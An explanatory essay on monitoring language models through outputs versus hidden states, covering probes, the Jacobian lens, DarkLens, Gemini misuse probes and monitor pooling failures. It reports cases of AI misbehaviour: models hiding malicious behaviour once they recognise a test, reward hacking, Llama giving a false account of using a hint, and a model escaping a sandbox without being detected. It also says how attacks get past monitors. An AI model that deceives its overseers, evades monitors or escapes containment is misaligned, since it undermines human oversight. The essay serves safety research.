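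But the gap between the logits of "YES" and "NO" was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. The gap was always above zero, so the model always answered "YES". Requiring a gap of about 2.9 before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it almost as much. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.980 for the logits and 0.989 for the probe, so the logits separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well as the probe did.

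Part of the probe's success also came from plausibility. A probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, since some altered conclusions sounded odd. When the change only swapped roles within the sentence, the score without premises fell to 0.592, while the score with premises was 0.915. So the models did check the logic to some extent, but the overall score overstates how well they did it.

When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted errors at least as well as the probes did. Many errors were unfinished sentences, which a probe can detect without information about the right answer. A study that finds truth in hidden states should therefore test what a reader could learn from the text and the logits alone.

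Villuri and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover the hidden facts in *Inside-Out*, because that study ranked answers to the same question, and moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. *Inside-Out* also compared the probe with the model's own probability of "True" and still found a gap between them.

Many of those facts may belong to the second case, because models can retrieve them in a different context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analyzed 4 million responses from 13 models and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. The models often failed to recall rare facts, or facts asked about in reverse, but recovered some of them by reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning lets models produce answers they otherwise miss even after many attempts. Less capable models gained more.

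### Does inert knowledge matter for safety?

The simplest argument for disregarding information a model never acts on is that the model can't use it to plan, deceive or do harm. Cooney and colleagues describe a modest role for lie detectors: preventing harmful behavior, whatever the model believes. For that purpose, a signal that only correlates with misbehavior is good enough, and information unconnected to behavior is of little interest.

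Information that a model never acts on can still be useful to an overseer if it is accurate. If a probe shows that the camera will be tampered with, the overseer has a reason to stop the plan, even if that information doesn't affect the predictor's output. Unused information might even have an advantage over the model's stated answers, because training creates no direct incentive to distort it but may push the answers toward what people like to hear.

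The weakness of this argument is that the overseer has to know the probe is accurate in cases people can't judge themselves. When a model uses the information, the overseer can run an additional check. Removing the information about tampering from the predictor's states should change the predicted video, and a probe that had only learned what people believe would probably fail this test. The overseer can't run this test on information the model doesn't use, so they have only the probe's record on easier questions, and truth probes have transferred poorly.

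Cooney and colleagues point out that testing a lie detector is similarly circular, because it requires a model known to believe the opposite of what it states, and establishing that is itself a form of lie detection. They used trained models whose beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. Three detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85% when a prompt told models to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the trained models, where chance is 50%. If detectors do this badly on beliefs that affect behavior, there is little basis for confident claims about beliefs that don't affect it.

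The stronger reason for concern is that a model may later use information it doesn't act on now. Gekhman and colleagues warn that undisclosed knowledge could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. A new prompt or a longer chain of reasoning may be enough to bring it out, and fine-tuning can restore facts that a model had stopped giving. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to reason in ways that help them recall facts. A developer who checks for dangerous knowledge only with direct questions may therefore underestimate what the model, or a later version of it, can provide.

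This concern is greatest for information that a simple probe can decode, because a small change might be enough for the model to start using it. The concern is weaker when only a powerful decoder can extract the information, because the model would also have to learn the decoder's computation. In that case, the hidden state may be no more dangerous than the text it came from.

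## Should oversight watch the output bottlenecks?

A company that runs a language model has to decide whether to look for signs of misuse or bad behavior only in the model's outputs or also in the hidden states that produce them. The geometry of readouts supports watching only the outputs when the concern is a single token, but an overseer usually cares about longer stretches of behavior and the reasons behind them.

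### The argument from sufficiency

Let h be everything a model has computed when it picks a token y, and let r(h) be the list of logits. The sampling program uses only the logits, so

P(y | h) = P(y | r(h)).

Statisticians call r(h) a sufficient summary of h for predicting y. Someone who knows the logits can't predict the token any better by learning the rest of h.

A summary that predicts the output can be far smaller than the model's internal state. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per state holds about 131 million numbers after reading 1,000 tokens. If it is choosing among the answers A, B, C and D, three logit differences predict the choice as well as all those numbers do.

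Outputs are also convenient to watch. A model affects the world only through what it writes and the tools it calls, so a harmful action has to show up there. An outside auditor can read text without access to the model's weights or training a probe. If a monitor could recognize every harmful output before it took effect, a developer wouldn't need to inspect hidden states to prevent harm.

### Where the argument fails

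A summary that is sufficient for the next token may not be sufficient for later tokens, because attention can carry information to later positions even when the current readout blocks it.

A summary can contain all the relevant information about what a model will do, but in a form that a monitor can't use. The text so far is such a summary, because a model with fixed weights computes all its states from the text, and only the random draws add anything. Yet nobody can tell from the text what the model will do without running it. Running the model ahead of time helps, but it can miss rare actions, and an agent's behavior also depends on what users and websites send back.

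A harmful course of action can also be made up of steps that look harmless. An agent could steal a file by opening it, compressing it and uploading it. Each step is routine, so the theft is apparent only when the steps are viewed together.

A model can also produce the same output for different reasons. In the two-token example, the states (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −5) gave the same logits. Suppose the third coordinate encodes the model's prediction of whether someone will check its work. The model does the work properly in both cases, but it might not in a context where a later layer uses that coordinate. An overseer needs that coordinate, which the readout blocks, to predict what the model will do when nobody is checking.

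Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) report a possible case in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. They trained a second model to answer questions about the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the second model mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, a law-related concept was among the most active in Llama's hidden states.

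A model that refuses requests in order to protect users might respond differently to a dangerous but legal request than one that refuses in order to avoid liability. The evidence is thin, though, because the question included the suggestion that Llama might be worried about itself, and the description of the active concept also covers full stops and references to future events. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test why a refusal happened.

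### What the Jacobian lens found in audits

The J-lens scores each token by how much a hidden state tends to favor it in present and future outputs. It therefore summarizes the state's influence on outputs beyond the next token, but only on average. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the results of using the lens in safety audits.

In some alignment evaluations, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that the model's output didn't make explicit. It also sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show malicious behavior that it had previously concealed. Its good behavior had therefore depended partly on recognizing the tests, which the output alone would not have revealed.

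That inference needs a control, because removing part of a model's internal state can also disrupt good behavior directly. In the deceptive role-plays described earlier, removing ethics-related vectors made even the original model more deceptive. The evidence for concealment is strong only if removing unrelated concepts leaves the behavior unchanged.

The researchers also tested the lens on two models that developers had trained to misbehave. In one, which exploited the biases of the reward models used in training, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These results show that the lens can reveal trained-in misbehavior, but not how often it would miss a fault that nobody expected or how often such words appear in a model without the fault.

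The audits support monitoring information on its way to the output more than monitoring the output itself. The revealing words appeared in intermediate layers, while in the last layers the lens mostly showed the next token. After a model was trained as an assistant, the lens also showed safety concerns while the model was still reading the user's message. A monitor in the intermediate layers could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything.

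Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the slopes at some positions in a text are noisy enough to corrupt the average from which researchers compute the lens. Their revised lens sorts hidden states into clusters, fits a separate map to each, and combines the maps with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. In early tests, it found unwritten intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens did.

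### Judging faithfulness from weak directions

The J-lens is poorly suited to information that affects later text without favoring particular words. The dark subspace seems to hold some such information, since swapping or shuffling dark parts disrupted models' use of a passage. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* uses this finding in DarkLens, a detector for answers that the source passage doesn't support.

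The detector measures the share of a hidden state's length that lies in the dark subspace:

dark share = ‖P_dark h‖ / ‖h‖,

where P_dark h is the dark part of h. In the earlier example of a state with a visible part of length 3 and a dark part of length 4, the dark share is 4/5 = 0.8. A low share suggests that the model is making little use of the passage. DarkLens combines this with a second signal, which measures how much the feed-forward networks change the logit lens's predictions. Large changes suggest that the model is drawing on what it learned in training.

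The researchers tested DarkLens on answers to questions and on two kinds of summaries. This table shows AUC scores averaged over three models for the first two tests and six for the third. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | What it reads | Answers (MS MARCO) | News summaries (CNN/DM) | One-sentence summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkLens | Hidden states | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| ReDeEP | Attention and hidden states | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
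| MaxProb | Output probabilities | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LN-Entropy | Output probabilities | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

DarkLens had or tied for the best score in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test. Most of its success came from the dark share, which alone did at least as well as the full detector in four of the six combinations where the researchers compared them. The particular directions also mattered. For Llama-2-7B on MS MARCO, the dark share scored 0.72, while the share in a random subspace of the same size scored 0.52.

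When the researchers read the dark share at different depths, the score generally rose through the middle layers and dropped near the last one. They recommend reading it at about 80% of the model's depth. This is good evidence against watching only the final state.

The DarkLens results are weaker evidence that outputs leave out what an overseer needs. On each test, the better of the two detectors based on output probabilities scored within about 0.04 of DarkLens, and individual scores varied by 0.02 to 0.10 between repeated runs. Someone who has the passage can also check an answer against it, so DarkLens mainly saves the work of checking. It can't detect an error that the model copies from the passage, and it needs access to the model's hidden states.

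### A monitor has a readout of its own

A monitor that reads hidden states is also a bottleneck, because it has to reduce millions of numbers to one decision. Some information is lost in that reduction, and it can still steer the model without raising an alarm.

Pooling causes many of these failures. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short texts, then placed harmful requests inside very long prompts made of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

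| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the scores at all positions | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with maximum pooling | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten neighboring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

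Averaging and attention pooling diluted the short requests, as the earlier arithmetic predicts, while maximum pooling raised false alarms on accidental spikes. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a 1,000-token text triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token text does so 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single spike without diluting a request that fills the window. Training attention pooling on long texts worked about as well but took 22 times the computing resources.

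The exact percentages depend on each probe's alarm threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds using other data and weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms.

Even with better pooling, the chosen probe missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that a model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the same prompts as text, missed 9%, 14% and 21%. So requests spread over several steps are hard for both kinds of monitor, though Gemini missed fewer of them in these tests.

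The probe's advantage is that it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in this result is large. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

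Other monitors make different compromises. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the last token, the mean score or attention pooling. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that pooling can also recover information that no single position retains. One of its probes measures how the coordinates vary together across positions, so it can distinguish values of (1, 5, 3) at three positions from (3, 3, 3), which have the same mean.

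*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of probe that can monitor a model while it writes. Stateless probes score each token from its own hidden state, while stateful probes also use earlier positions. A stateless probe can detect a plan that develops over many messages only if the model's attention has gathered the relevant information into the current token's hidden state.

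The software that runs a probe also affects what oversight the probe can provide. *Undercurrent* (2026) runs probes on live models, either inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop the model from writing but may slow it down, while an asynchronous probe only observes. If an inline probe takes too long, the text either continues unchecked or stops, depending on the operator's settings. An asynchronous probe reads from a queue of limited size, so the operator also has to decide what happens when the queue is full.

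Systems that read a model's hidden states and answer questions about them in words have bottlenecks too. Before answering a question, the system that Huang and colleagues built reduces each of Llama's hidden states to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. They tested whether it could recognize dangerous requests that had got past Llama's safeguards. For one kind of disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the success rate, so the limit had discarded useful information. For another, which presented the request as part of a dream, the version with the limit succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%.

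The system also revealed a hint that Llama tended not to disclose. The researchers asked Llama for very large prime numbers and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". Llama used the shortcut, but when asked whether it had used any, it tended to describe an invented mathematical trick instead. Readers of its hidden states mentioned the hint much more often. A person with the full prompt could also have found the hint, but Llama's explanation would have misled them.

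### When does a task force information into text?

Written reasoning is an unusual output bottleneck because it is fed back into the model as input. Attention can carry information to later positions but not to lower layers, so information from higher layers can return to the first layer only as written tokens.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each step of a calculation takes two layers and needs the result of the previous step. The model can do at most 30 steps in one pass through its layers. A calculation with 100 steps therefore takes at least four passes, and the model has to write intermediate results into the text at least three times. An overseer can read that text, although the model might write the results in a form that people can't follow. Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and others, who argue that models struggle to evade monitors without significant help on tasks that require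 written reasoning.

The text is not a bottleneck when the model can finish the relevant steps within one pass, and newer models can do more in one pass. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) testing how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but doing this consistently over tens of thousands of words is still hard for them.

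Steps that don't appear in the text may still be readable in the hidden states. Brauer and colleagues decoded the calculations that models performed over rows of dots, without training a probe or knowing the right answers. They applied the logit lens at every dot and layer, subtracted the average result over all questions and combined what remained into a list of 50 tokens. A language model then picked out the likely intermediate values and was right 82% to 94% of the time. These values were single numbers, names or words, so the method may not work as well for a complicated plan.

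### What developers and governments do now

Overseers of AI agents commonly use a second AI agent as a monitor. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor typically reviews the first agent's actions and the text in which it plans them. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

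One of AISI's tests shows the risk of watching actions alone. Models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. As 凤凰网科技 reports, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off got out of the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

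Developers are responding by reading hidden states more often. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

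*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such translation method. One part of the system describes a hidden state in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training compares the rebuilt state with the original, so nobody has to label what the state means.

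The description is again a bottleneck. If training rewards descriptions for matching the whole state, it favors describing whatever accounts for most of the variation. The part that matters most for behavior can account for much less of it, as the J-space did.

Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, that the method's descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer it reads. Dubach recommends confirming repeated themes by other means before treating them as audit findings. One such theme, that the model recognized a test, appeared for 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations.

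That contrast is useful because recognition was rare in ordinary use, and it would be less useful for a model that almost always suspected a test. In one alignment evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases. An alarm for that suspicion would go off in almost every run, so it would hardly help an overseer tell runs apart. The overseer would learn more by removing the suspicion from the model's hidden states and checking whether its behavior changed.

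According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

### Three policies

An overseer can read only the outputs, read only the hidden states, or read both and investigate when they disagree.

| Policy | What it is best at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the outputs | Harm that is visible in the text or the action | Concealed reasons and plans the model has not yet acted on |
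| Read the hidden states | Early warnings and unstated reasons | Information that the probe or its pooling rule blocks |
| Read both and investigate disagreements | Mistakes by either monitor | Behavior that gets past both |

Reading the outputs is enough when someone can check each result and a mistake is easy to reverse, for example when a model drafts an email for a person to edit. Reading only the hidden states is hard to justify, since text is easy to collect and monitors that read text did better on several kinds of attack in the Gemini tests. For agents that can do serious damage, the evidence favors reading both.

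How much the second monitor adds depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. In the Gemini tests, the probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks and the text reader missed 21%. If their misses were independent, only 9% of the attacks would get past both. If the probe also missed every attack that the text reader missed, 21% would. Kramár and colleagues don't report the overlap. A disguise that changes how the model itself represents a request could well get past both monitors.

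If a probe flags the hidden states but the output looks harmless, the probe may be wrong, the model may hold the information without using it, or the model may be about to act on it. Changing the flagged representation and running the model again can help distinguish these cases. If the output is harmful but the probe flagged nothing, the model may have made an honest mistake, or the probe may have a blind spot that new training examples could fix.

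People can't investigate every disagreement. The chosen Gemini probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 7,000 per million harmless prompts. Having a language model check uncertain cases first reduces that work, but it misses cases where the probe is confident and wrong, because those never reach the language model. To find them, an overseer would have to run the language model on a random sample of prompts the probe had cleared.

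Whichever policy a developer chooses, training a model to satisfy a monitor can make that monitor less reliable.
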